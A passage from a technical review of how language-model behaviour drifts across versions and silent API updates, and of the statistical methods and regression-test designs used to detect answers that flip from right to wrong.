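OpenAI told customers much less about what had changed. The June announcement covers function calling, longer inputs, lower prices and a GPT-3.5 that follows system messages more reliably. It does not mention opinion questions, shorter refusals or code wrapped in backticks. The July note lists refusal behaviour as something OpenAI was trying to improve, but does not name the tasks that may have got worse. Customers knew when to rerun their regression tests but had little help deciding what to test. Willison complained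 about this lack of detail when he asked for release notes.

OpenAI updated some models by moving an alias to a new version. In November, it instead offered a preview of GPT-4 Turbo under its own name, gpt-4-1106-preview, so developers could try it by changing the model name in their requests.

### Daily records of an alias

*ChatLog* (2023), the earlier project that had found mostly small shifts, was better placed to detect a silent update. Tu, Li and colleagues sent their questions to the alias "gpt-3.5-turbo", so they got whichever version OpenAI was serving to customers who had not pinned one.

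From March 5, they asked the same 1,000 questions three times a day. The questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. One of their scores was the share of words in the model's answer that also appeared in a human reference answer:

| Period in 2023 | Average score |
|---|---|
| March 5 to March 23 | 0.2816 |
| March 24 to May 9 | 0.2965 |
| May 10 to June 27 | 0.2960 |
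| June 28 to August 14 | 0.2457 |
| August 15 to October 2 | 0.2457 |

The score jumped twice but otherwise stayed almost level for weeks at a time. Within each period, its day-to-day standard deviation was at most 0.0035, so neither jump looks like chance. The June jump came the day after OpenAI had said it would switch the alias.

The jump on March 24 has no such explanation. OpenAI had promised an update for April, and in June it described that month's release as the first update. Tu and colleagues conclude that the model changed in March, which would make this a silent update. A change in the serving software or in their collection program could also have caused the jump. Sending the same questions to the fixed snapshot gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 each day would have helped separate these causes.

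Drift can also affect software that never calls the model. Tu and colleagues trained programs to recognise ChatGPT's writing, using answers from before January 18, and tested them on answers from March to June. The best existing method missed 7.6% of ChatGPT's texts. Adding ten measures of style and content that had stayed stable over time reduced this to 2.2%, though the researchers chose those measures using the same daily record that supplied the test texts.

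### Why the two projects disagreed

Besides the daily questions, Tu and colleagues ran 20 standard language tests every month from March to September. Only two of the 120 changes from one month to the next were larger than five percentage points. One was a fall from 58.1 to 48.2 in reading comprehension between March and April, and the other a fall from 82.4 to 74.8 in spam detection between June and July. (Tu and colleagues say that most abilities improved, but in their own table 16 of the 20 scores were lower in September than in March.)

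Timing explains a little of the difference from Chen and colleagues' results. *ChatLog* first appeared in April 2023, before the June update. But its later data cover the period after that update, and the average score fell by only about two points between June and July.

The choice of model also matters, because Tu and colleagues did not test GPT-4. But GPT-3.5 alone gained 27 points on prime numbers in the other study.

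The choice of tasks probably matters most. The monthly tests contain thousands of varied texts, and the model usually has to pick a label for each. A new habit, such as refusing to give opinions or putting backticks around code, affects few of those answers. Chen and colleagues used several tasks in which one habit could decide almost every result. They say they wanted to show that large drift exists on simple tasks, not to assess the models as a whole. We therefore can't use their findings to estimate how much a typical customer's results changed.

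Tu and colleagues' monthly averages shifted only slightly, but many individual answers could still have changed, as they did on the medical exam, where GPT-3.5's score stayed nearly constant.

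## From late 2023: regression tests for models reached through an API

After OpenAI's warning of July 2023, API customers had to test for themselves which tasks had got worse. Ma, Yang and Kästner explored what such tests should look like in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2024). Their example was toxicity detection, which websites use to moderate discussions. They asked five models from the GPT-3.5 family, with the temperature at 0, to label texts "toxic" or "non-toxic". The texts were 1,000 comments from the Civil Comments platform (41 toxic) and 174 discussions from GitHub, a code-sharing site (74 toxic).

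They tried four prompts on each model: a short instruction before the text, the same instruction after the text, a detailed description of what counts as toxic, and the short instruction with two labelled examples. These are the accuracies on the 1,000 comments:

| Model | Released | Short | Short, after text | Detailed | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | 80.3% | 58.7% | 86.1% | 82.2% |
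| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | 86.2% | 81.4% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | March 2023 | 76.7% | 74.3% | 91.5% | 73.3% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | June 2023 | 67.1% | 74.5% | 92.8% | 77.4% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 2023 | 68.8% | 51.8% | 73.3% | 82.0% |

Ma and colleagues treated every pairing of an older model with a newer one as a possible update, which gave ten pairs. They compared each pair using four prompts and two sets of texts, for a total of 80 comparisons. Accuracy fell in 47 of them (58.8%), and by more than five points in 33 of those 47.

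Most of these pairs are different products, and some need a different kind of API request. Only the step from gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 to gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 happened behind a single alias. For that step, accuracy fell in three of the eight comparisons, and only once by more than five points. The 58.8% is therefore closer to what customers face when a model is retired, and a poor guide to how often a silent update does harm. For example, OpenAI was about to shut down text-davinci-003, and customers who moved to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would have lost between 11 and 30 points on the comments, depending on their prompt.

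The effect of the alias switch also depended on the prompt. On the comments, the short prompt lost 9.6 points, while the prompt with examples gained 5.1 according to the paper's text, or 4.1 according to its table.

Labelling every comment "non-toxic" would be right 95.9% of the time, and none of the 20 results in the table beats that. Because so few comments are toxic, most of the models' errors must be false alarms. In the worst result, with 51.8% accuracy, the model labelled at least 441 harmless comments toxic.

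This may explain why moving from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 raised average accuracy by 11.8 points on the comments but lowered it by 16.8 on the GitHub discussions. Ma and colleagues suspect that differences in the new model's training were responsible. Whatever the cause, both changes would follow if the new model called fewer texts toxic, since only 4% of the comments are toxic, compared with 43% of the GitHub discussions. With the short prompt, text-davinci-003 got 114 GitHub discussions right, only 14 more than the program that always answers "non-toxic". GPT-4's results on prime numbers depended on the mix of test inputs in the same way.

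### Which answers flipped

Across all the comparisons, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong. In 29 of the 33 comparisons where accuracy rose, at least one correct answer became wrong. For example, updating from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 raised accuracy by 7.7 points on the comments with the detailed prompt, but made 1.8% of the previously correct answers wrong, or about 15 comments.

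To see whether flips occurred on borderline texts, the researchers ran each model 20 times on every text at a temperature of 0.7. They measured the spread of its answers as entropy, which is zero when all 20 are the same. Flipped texts had a higher average entropy than the rest (for the comments, 0.171 compared with 0.051). Yet 63.8% of the regressions were on texts where all 20 answers were the same.

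Twenty matching answers make it very unlikely that the model was almost evenly split between two answers, so many of these regressions, like those in image classifiers, were not borderline cases. Twenty matching answers don't prove that the model is certain, because one that gives a different answer 5% of the time will give the same answer all 20 times in about 36% of cases.

The June snapshot of GPT-3.5 was also less consistent than the March one. On comments whose label did not flip, average entropy rose from 0.006 to 0.025. Chen and colleagues also found the June snapshot less consistent when they ran each of the two twice on opinion polls.

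On GitHub, 90% of the regressions were on toxic discussions. Researchers had already labelled these by topic, target and severity in an earlier study, so Ma and colleagues could look for patterns:

| Slice | Share of toxic discussions | Share of regressions among them |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered by politics | 25.7% | 33.3% |
| Aimed at code | 21.6% | 33.3% |
| Severe | 54.1% | 66.7% |

These differences are only suggestive, because the politics slice contains just 19 discussions and the code slice 16. All three shares in the last column are also exact thirds, which may mean that they were calculated from few flips.

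### A test for each slice

In ordinary software, one failed test usually means a bug. With about one prediction in nine going from right to wrong, treating each such change as a failure would block nearly every model update. But overall accuracy can hide losses on a slice of the data. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend testing each slice separately and failing the test if the score falls by more than an agreed amount.

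The threshold only makes sense if the slice is large enough. On a slice of 19 discussions, one net flip lowers the score by 5.3 points, so a five-point threshold would fail the update over a single discussion. On a slice of 200, the same threshold would allow ten net flips. Someone has to think of the slice, then collect and label the extra texts.

Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, tried to automate the search for slices. They worked with an agent that fixes bugs in real software projects. Their program reads the old version's logs and groups tasks on which the agent behaved alike and either mostly succeeded or mostly failed. When the model or the prompt changes, the developer runs a few tasks from each group. The program uses the new logs to predict which groups have got worse, so the developer can test those first. Muse and colleagues report that this found regressed groups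 sooner than testing the groups in random order.

One of their comparisons replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model. The share of bugs fixed rose from 71.4% to 76.8%, but the score fell in seven of the 52 groups of tasks. They counted any fall, and each group had between 5 and 16 tasks, so a single task moved a group's score by 6 to 20 points and some of the seven falls may well be due to chance. The method also needs detailed logs of every step the agent took, so it offers little to a developer who sends single questions and gets single answers.

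### Keeping old prompts

Suppose a developer used text-davinci-003 to moderate comments and tested two prompts. The detailed prompt scored 93.8% and the one with examples scored 93.3%, so she kept the detailed prompt and deleted the other. When she had to move to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the detailed prompt's score dropped to 73.3%, while the deleted prompt would have scored 82.0%.

Ma and colleagues conclude that developers should keep a history of their prompts, record which model each result came from, and test old prompts again when the model changes. Testing four prompts on all 1,174 texts takes 4,696 requests per model, or about 94,000 if each request is run 20 times. Choosing the best of several prompts on one test suite favours one that happens to suit those inputs, so its score is likely to be a little too high. Scoring the chosen prompt on a second set of texts, kept for the final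 check, would correct for this but require more labelling.

### Allowing for answers that vary

Even at a temperature of 0, a hosted model's answers can vary enough for the same test to pass on one run and fail on another. Ma and colleagues call for statistical tests that account for this variation, but do not develop any.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes three verdicts for agents: pass, fail and inconclusive, which means there were too few runs to tell a regression from noise. It estimates that detecting a ten-point fall in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the fall. At $5 to $15 a run, running a suite of 50 scenarios once would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

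The estimate of 100 runs is right for detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80% if the old rate is already known exactly. If the developer has to measure the old rate too, the usual formula gives a little over 200 runs of each version.

Testers can save money by checking results as they come in and stopping once they are clear enough. Bhardwaj reports that this cut the number of runs by 78%, which would still leave a bill of $5,500 to $16,500. His own experiments cost only $227 for 7,605 runs, or about three cents each, so they don't show how well the method works on long and expensive tasks. He also proposes running some tests on saved logs at no extra cost. This can reveal gaps in a test suite, but logs of the old model can't show how its replacement will behave.

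### How large a suite has to be

A fixed suite can reveal only failures that its inputs trigger, so its size matters.

Suppose an update breaks 0.5% of the requests a service receives. At 100,000 requests a day, that is 500 failures. The developer has a suite of 200 inputs drawn at random from real requests. Each has a 99.5% chance of being unaffected, so the chance that the suite contains no affected input at all is:

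0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

More than a third of such suites would miss the failure. The developer needs about 600 inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one that is affected.

One failure is also easy to dismiss, because it lowers the pass rate of a 200-input suite by half a percentage point, which most thresholds would allow and which could be noise. A developer who wants at least five failures, enough to notice what they have in common, needs about 1,830 inputs for a 95% chance of getting them.

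Testing slices of traffic separately can catch failures more reliably with far fewer requests. Suppose the update breaks only one kind of request, which makes up 2% of traffic, and a quarter of those requests fail. The overall failure rate is the same 0.5%. If the developer includes 20 requests of this kind in her tests, the chance of missing the failure is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. But she has to know beforehand that this kind of request needs its own tests.

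These calculations assume that the suite resembles real traffic. The choice of test data matters because, in the toxicity study, a developer who tested on Civil Comments would have accepted text-davinci-003 and one who tested on GitHub would have rejected it. Traffic also changes, so a suite that was representative last year may not be now.

### What the pass rule ignores

A larger suite doesn't help if its pass rule can't detect what has changed. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol on 300 prompts that test whether a model follows instructions. They checked the same answers as written (the strict score) and after removing some surface formatting (the loose score). After the update, the strict score fell by 3.9 points, from 64.6% to 60.7%, while the loose score fell by only 0.04 points.

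Which score matters depends on whether a person or a program reads the answer, as with the backticks around GPT-4's code in 2023. Xu and Wu recommend reporting both scores.

Tone and style are harder to check, and developers often rely on them without putting them in the prompt. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, drew up 60 requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated only half of the requirements for its task. The researchers checked the answers of successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 against both the stated and unstated requirements, using short programs or another language model as the judge.

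Compliance fell in 22.9% of cases when the model changed. It fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases where the prompt did not state the requirement, almost twice the share for stated requirements. The August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May snapshot to write text that is easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it. A test suite that checks only whether the travel advice is correct would not detect this change.

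Putting every requirement in the prompt only partly solves the problem. The models met 98.7% of requirements given one at a time, but GPT-4o met only 85.0% when a prompt contained 19. Yang and colleagues recommend testing the unstated requirements too. Their judge agreed with people 95.6% of the time, so a small fall in measured compliance could be due to judging errors. The whole study took more than 1.5 million model calls, far more than most developers could repeat for each update.

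### Tests that have become too easy

A test is saturated when models pass nearly all of it. Before their main study, Xu and Wu took 30 questions from each of 11 public tests and ran them ten times on each of three GPT-5 models. They looked for questions that at least one model got right between 10% and 90% of the time. MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of general knowledge, had only two such questions. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had eight, as did IFEval, a common test of instruction following.

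Xu and Wu left these tests out because questions that every model always gets right, or always gets wrong, don't show how the models differ. A developer may still have reason to keep them, because a question that the old model always answers correctly can expose a serious failure in the new one, as the CheckList sentences did for BERT-large. The risk is that developers will treat a perfect score on easy questions as evidence about difficult ones.

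### Contracts and frozen suites

Several papers from 2026 try to turn this advice into a routine. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) suggest that a company write an internal contract listing what the model must do for the company's software to work. The company would group its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and hold back any update that breaks the contract until someone has reviewed it.

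Their example is an assistant that writes code for servers. The contract might require that over 95% of the database code pass its tests, that every output in JSON (a structured format that programs can read) be valid, and that no code fail a security check. Under these rules, a better average can't make up for broken JSON. A contract requiring code that runs as delivered would have caught GPT-4's backticks in June 2023.

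Chishti and colleagues tried this on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 prompts, entered them by hand on Claude's website, and ran each three to five times. Results varied most on tasks with structured output. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of data. Most of the comparisons were between models of different sizes or generations, so they provide little evidence about updates to a model whose name stays the same.

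One result did suggest a silent update. A database function written by Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect a change in Anthropic's systems. But they observed this only once, and they also saw the same prompt pass in one run and fail in another, so ordinary variation could explain the difference.

Three to five runs are too few to support strict limits. A model that fails a prompt 45% of the time will still pass five runs in a row about once in 20 attempts. In a large suite, a limit of 100% can be too strict, since a model that formats 99.9% of its answers correctly will miss it in about 63% of tests with 1,000 answers. Chishti and colleagues say they set their limits by intuition, and leave open how to choose them, how to know that a suite covers enough, and how to keep the cost down.

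Some format failures are easier to prevent than to test for. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends using a provider's structured-output mode where there is one, because it can guarantee the format. The paper also recommends pinned versions, automatic format checks and canary tests, which give early warning of a change by checking for behaviour typical of the current model. Valid JSON can still contain a wrong answer, so the other tests remain necessary.

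*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) adapts the idea to fields such as healthcare and finance. It divides risks into six categories: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability after changes, and deliberate misuse. From its tests for these risks, a company picks a small frozen suite that covers its main uses and past failures. It reruns the suite whenever it changes the model, the prompt templates, the document ranking, or a large part of the documents. The wording of an answer may change, but a new factual error or a weaker refusal counts as a regression.

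Zhou drew on his experience with an assistant that answers questions about clinical research software. He acknowledges that nobody has evaluated the framework across several organisations, and that it sets no metrics or thresholds. It also relies on specialists to write reference answers and judge doubtful cases, and he expects their time to be a bottleneck. He proposes testing high-risk uses thoroughly and starting with lighter checks elsewhere.

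A suite that runs only after a known change will miss a silent update. *PRISM* (2026) describes a system that reruns its full suite for customer-service chatbots every day. If a test that used to pass now fails, the system treats this as drift, rewrites the prompt and shows the new version to an operator for approval. It aims to detect drift within 24 hours, but can detect only what its tests cover. Daily testing also produces more false alarms. If each of 200 tests failed by chance 1% of the time, there would be at least one false alarm on 87% of days. PRISM also uses a language model to judge the conversations, so an update to the judge could look like a change in the chatbot.

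Frozen suites go out of date as well. Zhou recommends turning newly discovered attacks into regression tests, but a new test can show a regression only if the developer also has the old model's result. Since providers retire their snapshots, the developer has to write the test and run it on the old model before the shutdown date.

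## 2024–2026: which flips between language model versions are real, and whether they can be prevented

A company that runs an open language model on its own machines controls the training, so it can try to prevent negative flips as well as test for them. Such companies often download a large general model, called a base model, and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each task. When a new base model comes out, they have to train new adapters. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) measured how many answers this kind of update breaks and tried to reduce the number.

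They studied four updates: Llama 1 to Llama 2 from Meta, Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 (chat models built on those two), and two steps in Microsoft's Phi series of small models. There were also four tasks. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible of four continuations of a scene, PIQA asks which of two ways of doing something would work, GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and SAMSum asks for summaries of chat conversations. These are the negative flip rates, as shares of all inputs:

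| Update | HellaSwag | PIQA | GSM8K | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2 | 10.27% | 11.59% | 8.49% | 48.96% |
| Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | 10.48% | 9.90% | 11.60% | 49.69% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2 | 3.09% | 6.20% | 5.88% | 54.70% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5 | 2.47% | 7.78% | 2.01% | 32.60% |

Llama 2 was only 0.17 points more accurate than Llama 1 on HellaSwag, but of the 10,000 questions, it got about 1,000 wrong that Llama 1 had got right. Echterhoff and colleagues observe that flips are most common when the two versions are about equally accurate.

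The lowest rate in the table is misleading, though, because Phi 1 solved only 3.41% of the mathematics problems, so few correct answers could become wrong. Phi 1.5 got 59% of those solved problems wrong, the highest such share for any of these updates on the three tasks with right and wrong answers.

Some of these flips would have happened even without a new base model. Every update here includes a newly trained adapter, and in 2021 retraining the same text classifier with a different random seed produced flips. Echterhoff and colleagues report how much accuracy varied between seeds in one case, but not how many answers flipped.

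They also count a wider kind of flip, in which the new model is wrong and gives a different answer from the old one. This adds cases where one wrong answer replaces another, which they include because users may have learned to work around a familiar mistake. The wider count makes no difference on PIQA, where each question has only one wrong answer.

### When a summary counts as worse

The rates for summaries are so high because of how the researchers defined a flip. They scored each summary with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words it shares with a summary written by a person. They then took the difference for each conversation:

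D = score of the new summary − score of the old summary

Any D below zero counts as a negative flip, however small. Two different summaries rarely get exactly the same score, so if two models are equally good, each will score higher about half the time. The flip rate will then be close to 50% even if the update has only changed the wording. Llama's average score rose slightly, from 32.06 to 32.28, while 48.96% of its summaries counted as negative flips.

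The score can also fall when a summary improves. Suppose the reference summary is "Tom will pick up Anna at six." The old model writes "Tom will pick up Anna at seven", which shares six of its seven words with the reference and scores 0.86. The new model writes "Tom will collect Anna at six" and scores 0.77. The new summary corrects the time, but it counts as a negative flip because its score is lower.

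A fairer count would include only drops larger than those between two runs of the unchanged old model. The noise baseline for GPT-3.5's poll answers in 2023 was similar. Someone would still have to read a sample of the summaries to check whether the larger drops involve factual errors.

### Training an adapter to stay close to the old model

To reduce flips, Echterhoff and colleagues train a "compatibility adapter" for the new base model. They start with the ordinary new adapter and continue training it on the same task. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token of a training answer, the program checks whether the adapter's first choice is correct. If it is, the program pushes the adapter towards the probabilities of the ordinary new model. If it isn't, the program pushes it towards those of the old model:

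loss per token = m × KL(old, current) + (1 − m) × KL(new, current)

Here m is 1 if the new adapter's current first choice is wrong and 0 if it is right. KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Focal distillation trained the new image classifier to match the old one on every example, and more strongly on those the old one had got right. This method trains the adapter to match the old model only where the adapter's first choice is wrong, even if the old model was wrong there too.

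The researchers compared several rules on PIQA with the Llama update. Their own rule reduced negative flips by 34%. Copying the old model at every token reduced them by 26%, and copying it only where it was right reduced them by 20%. Yan and colleagues had also found that copying only the old model's correct answers worked less well than copying all its answers.

| Update and task | Accuracy, ordinary adapter | Accuracy, compatibility adapter | NFR, ordinary | NFR, compatibility |
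|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, HellaSwag | 72.91% | 79.53% | 10.27% | 6.10% |
| Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5, HellaSwag | 71.54% | 78.10% | 10.48% | 6.42% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, HellaSwag | 78.02% | 77.86% | 3.09% | 3.33% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, GSM8K | 48.18% | 50.68% | 5.88% | 4.17% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, GSM8K | 30.02% | 26.99% | 2.01% | 1.97% |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 40% in negative flips, comes from the first row. More than half of that reduction could come from better accuracy. The compatibility adapter made 24% fewer errors overall, and the relative NFR, which corrects for this, fell by about a fifth, from 0.52 to 0.41.

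The gain in accuracy is hard to explain. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that the adapter combines knowledge from the two versions. However, it also had more training than the ordinary adapter, and they report no run with the extra training but without the old model.

When the old model was much weaker, the method did little or made things worse. In the last row, it prevented at most one negative flip in about 1,300 problems and gave about 40 fewer correct answers overall. On summaries, the method reduced flips by 16% to 27%, though the definition of a flip makes those figures hard to interpret.

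The developer needs both models in memory during training, but only the new one afterwards. The method also requires both versions to divide text into the same tokens. Echterhoff and colleagues did not try it on updates that change the vocabulary, such as Llama 2 to Llama 3.

### Ten answers to every question

All these flip counts compare one answer from the old model with one from the new, so they can include chance flips and miss real changes. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tried to separate chance from real change by asking every question ten times.

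He used 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro on physics, law, psychology and economics, with the temperature at 0.7 so that answers could vary. The two updates were Llama 3 to 3.1, which raised accuracy from 37.0% to 38.6%, and Qwen 2.5 to 3, which raised it from 44.9% to 47.7%. All four models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters.

To decide which questions had changed, Cacioli borrowed the reliable change index from clinical psychology, where therapists use it to judge whether a patient's score has moved by more than measurement error. For each question:

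index = (new success rate − old success rate) / S

S is the standard error of the difference, which combines the measurement errors of the two versions. He estimated each version's error by splitting its ten answers to each question into two sets of five and checking how well the sets agreed across all the questions. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. S was 0.085 for Llama and 0.055 for Qwen, so the success rate had to change by more than 0.167 for Llama and 0.107 for Qwen.

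For Llama, he also compared the results with a single run of each version at a temperature of 0:

| | Single runs differ | Single runs agree |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable change** | 246 | 179 |
| **No reliable change** | 83 | 1,489 |

Single runs missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes (42%). Of the 329 changes they showed, 83 (25%) were not reliable. The abstract gives this 25% as a share of the unchanged questions, but that share is about 5% (83 of 1,572).

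A single run at temperature 0 can miss a fall in the success rate on a question from 95% to 60%, because the correct answer may remain the model's first choice. A customer who uses a higher temperature will see eight times as many failures on that question. For a customer who uses temperature 0, the single run is the more relevant test.

### How often an unchanged question would be flagged

The exact figures depend on Cacioli's threshold, which is too low for the questions that matter most. With ten answers per version, success rates move in steps of 0.1, so thresholds of 0.167 and 0.107 both require a difference of at least two correct answers out of ten.

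Take a question that both versions answer correctly exactly half the time. The number of correct answers in each set of ten follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in ten coin tosses. The chance that two such sets differ by at least two is:

1 − P(no difference) − P(difference of one) = 1 − 0.176 − 0.320 ≈ 0.50

The method would therefore flag an unchanged question of this kind about half the time, although a threshold of 1.96 is meant to limit false flags to 5%. At a true success rate of 90%, the chance of a false flag is still 24%. It falls below 1% only when the model answers correctly nearly every time or almost never.

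The threshold is low because S is an average over all 2,000 questions, and most of them always got the same result, so they added almost no measurement error and pulled the average down. For a question with a true success rate of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.25 / 10), or about 0.22. A threshold based on that error would require a difference of at least five answers out of ten, which happens by chance about 4% of the time.

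Cacioli then removed the questions that never varied. For Llama, this left 952 questions, of which 34% had reliably improved and 28% had reliably deteriorated. The threshold works worst on these questions.

The Llama counts are also inconsistent. Those two percentages represent 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations, or 591 changes in the subset, but the paper reports only 426 changes across the full set of 2,000 questions. It also reports that 56.4% of the 952 questions, or 537, moved by at least two answers in ten. The count of 426 fits a threshold of three answers rather than two, but even that threshold would flag a question with an unchanged 50% chance of a correct answer about 26% of the time. The 42% figure for missed changes is based on the count of 426. The Qwen counts are consistent, with 560 changes in both places.

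### The comparison with chance

Cacioli checked his results against a permutation null, an estimate of what chance alone would produce. He randomly reassigned the version labels 1,000 times and counted the changes each time. An observed count above the 95th percentile of these counts is unlikely to be due to chance.

| | Improved | Deteriorated | 95th percentile by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 321 | 270 | 229 |
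| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 306 | 254 | 299 |

Qwen's deteriorations did not exceed the chance level, as he acknowledges, and its improvements barely did. But the two chance levels are almost exactly what one would get by tossing 426 and 560 coins and counting heads, which suggests that the program swapped each question's two sets of ten answers as whole blocks. A swap turns an improvement into a deterioration but leaves the total number of changed questions the same. Such a test can show whether improvements or deteriorations are more common, but not whether either count is larger than sampling noise.

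So the test shows neither that Qwen's deteriorations were noise nor that Llama's were real. Llama's figure of 270 exceeds the limit only because it comes from the count of 591, while the limit is based on the count of 426.

The larger changes are much harder to dismiss as noise. Llama's success rate moved by at least four answers in ten on about 300 questions. Chance would produce about 110 such changes even if all 952 questions had a true success rate of 0.5, the worst case for noise. For Qwen, about 470 questions moved that far, and chance would explain at most about 75. If nearly all of the real changes had been improvements, accuracy would have risen by more than the observed 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen. Both updates must therefore have improved many answers and worsened many others.

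The changes from the Llama update hardly overlapped with those from the Qwen update. Their correlation was only 0.11 on the questions Cacioli could compare across both. Llama got worse in physics and better in the other three subjects, while Qwen got worse in law.

### A sounder comparison

A better analysis would judge each question by its own variability. The tester asks both versions the same question many times, counts each version's right and wrong answers, and applies Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true success rates are equal. Ten answers per version are too few, because even a fall from nine correct to four gives a probability of about 5.7%, and a suite of 2,000 questions would produce many such falls by chance.

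Xu and Wu used this kind of design to compare OpenAI models. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions 50 times each, for a total of 135,000 answers. They counted a question as changed only if its success rate had moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was significant on Fisher's test. They corrected the test to limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged questions to 5%. If they could not tell from the data whether a question had changed, they called it inconclusive.

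For the update from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, they found:

| Test | Change in average score | Improved | Regressed | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| Hard mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% |
| Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% | 23.0% |

The other two comparisons, from GPT-5.4 to each later model, also showed regressions on every test, even where the average score had risen by 7.3 points. To estimate how many regressions would appear by chance, Xu and Wu pooled the 100 individual answers to each question and randomly reassigned them between the two models. In at least 95% of these shuffles, their rules flagged no questions. This is strong evidence that most of the regressions are real.

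Xu and Wu left out saturated tests, so their figure of 4% to 15% doesn't tell us what share of a typical customer's requests will get worse. They also finished collecting answers from one model before starting the next, so a change in OpenAI's systems during those two weeks would look like a difference between models.

A tester who only wants to know whether the model has got worse overall needs far fewer answers. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use a version of McNemar's test, which looks only at the questions that flipped. If the two versions are equally accurate, each flip is as likely to be positive as negative. The number of negative flips then follows:

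negative flips ~ Binomial(all flips, ½)

Suppose accuracy on 1,000 questions drops from 80% to 78%, with 55 negative flips and 35 positive ones. The chance of 55 or more heads in 90 coin tosses is about 2%, so the loss is probably real. A tester who treated the two scores as results from separate sets of questions would get a probability of about 14% and might dismiss the loss as noise.

But McNemar's test checks only whether losses outnumber gains. An update with 150 negative and 150 positive flips would pass, as did one compressed copy of Llama in which 8.7% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A customer who depended on the 150 lost answers would still be worse off.

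Kübler and colleagues also measured how many flips occur with no update at all. They ran the same copy of Llama 3.1 twice on about 25,000 questions, and 1.3% of the results changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. With different serving software or hardware, between 2.4% and 2.8% changed. Rounding errors cause these changes, which can occur even at temperature 0. About half are negative flips, so roughly one percentage point of any measured NFR may be noise. The Llama 2 update's rate of over 10% on HellaSwag is well above that.

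For scores such as ROUGE, they recommend a permutation test that uses the size of each change. Counting only which summary scored higher ignores this information.

A tester can reduce noise either by asking more questions or by collecting more answers to each one. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

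Data variance comes from the choice of questions, and prediction variance comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. On HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, two models that solve about half of them must differ by 11 points before an ordinary comparison is convincing. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang found that prediction variance was usually larger than data variance, so repeated answers are often a good use of a testing budget.

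### Lucky guesses

Multiple-choice tests add a further kind of false flip. If the old model guessed correctly and the new one guesses wrongly, the update has not destroyed any knowledge. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate how many flips arise in this way. On a question with k options, a model that guesses at random gives one right answer for every k − 1 wrong ones, so its errors indicate how often it was lucky:

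chance flips = (old error rate / (k − 1)) × new error rate

They subtract this from the measured NFR. The effect is large on difficult tests. Sheng and Lu studied flips in five updates to open models, using 448 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The models got only about 30% right. The formula predicts between 63 and 76 chance flips per update, and Sheng and Lu counted between 38 and 61, so none of those flips is good evidence of lost knowledge.

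The counts are below the prediction because the formula assumes that the two versions guess independently, but related models tend to favour the same options. The correction can therefore also remove real losses. Asking each question several times would be a better test of whether the old model's correct answer was a guess. Guessing matters less on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options. By the formula, it accounts for about 110 of the 365 flips in the update from Qwen 2.5 to 3.

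### Predicting which answers will flip

If developers could predict which answers an update would break, they could have a person check those answers or send those inputs to the old model. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs that a program can calculate while the models run. They tested five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, using two multiple-choice tests, two mathematics tests and two programming tests.

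The simplest sign is the new model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. The main alternatives compare the two versions:

| Signal | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Likelihood drift | How much less probable one version finds the other's answer than the other does |
| Token KL | How far the two versions' probabilities for the next token differ, averaged over an answer |
| Representation drift | How far the internal state of the model has moved for the same text |

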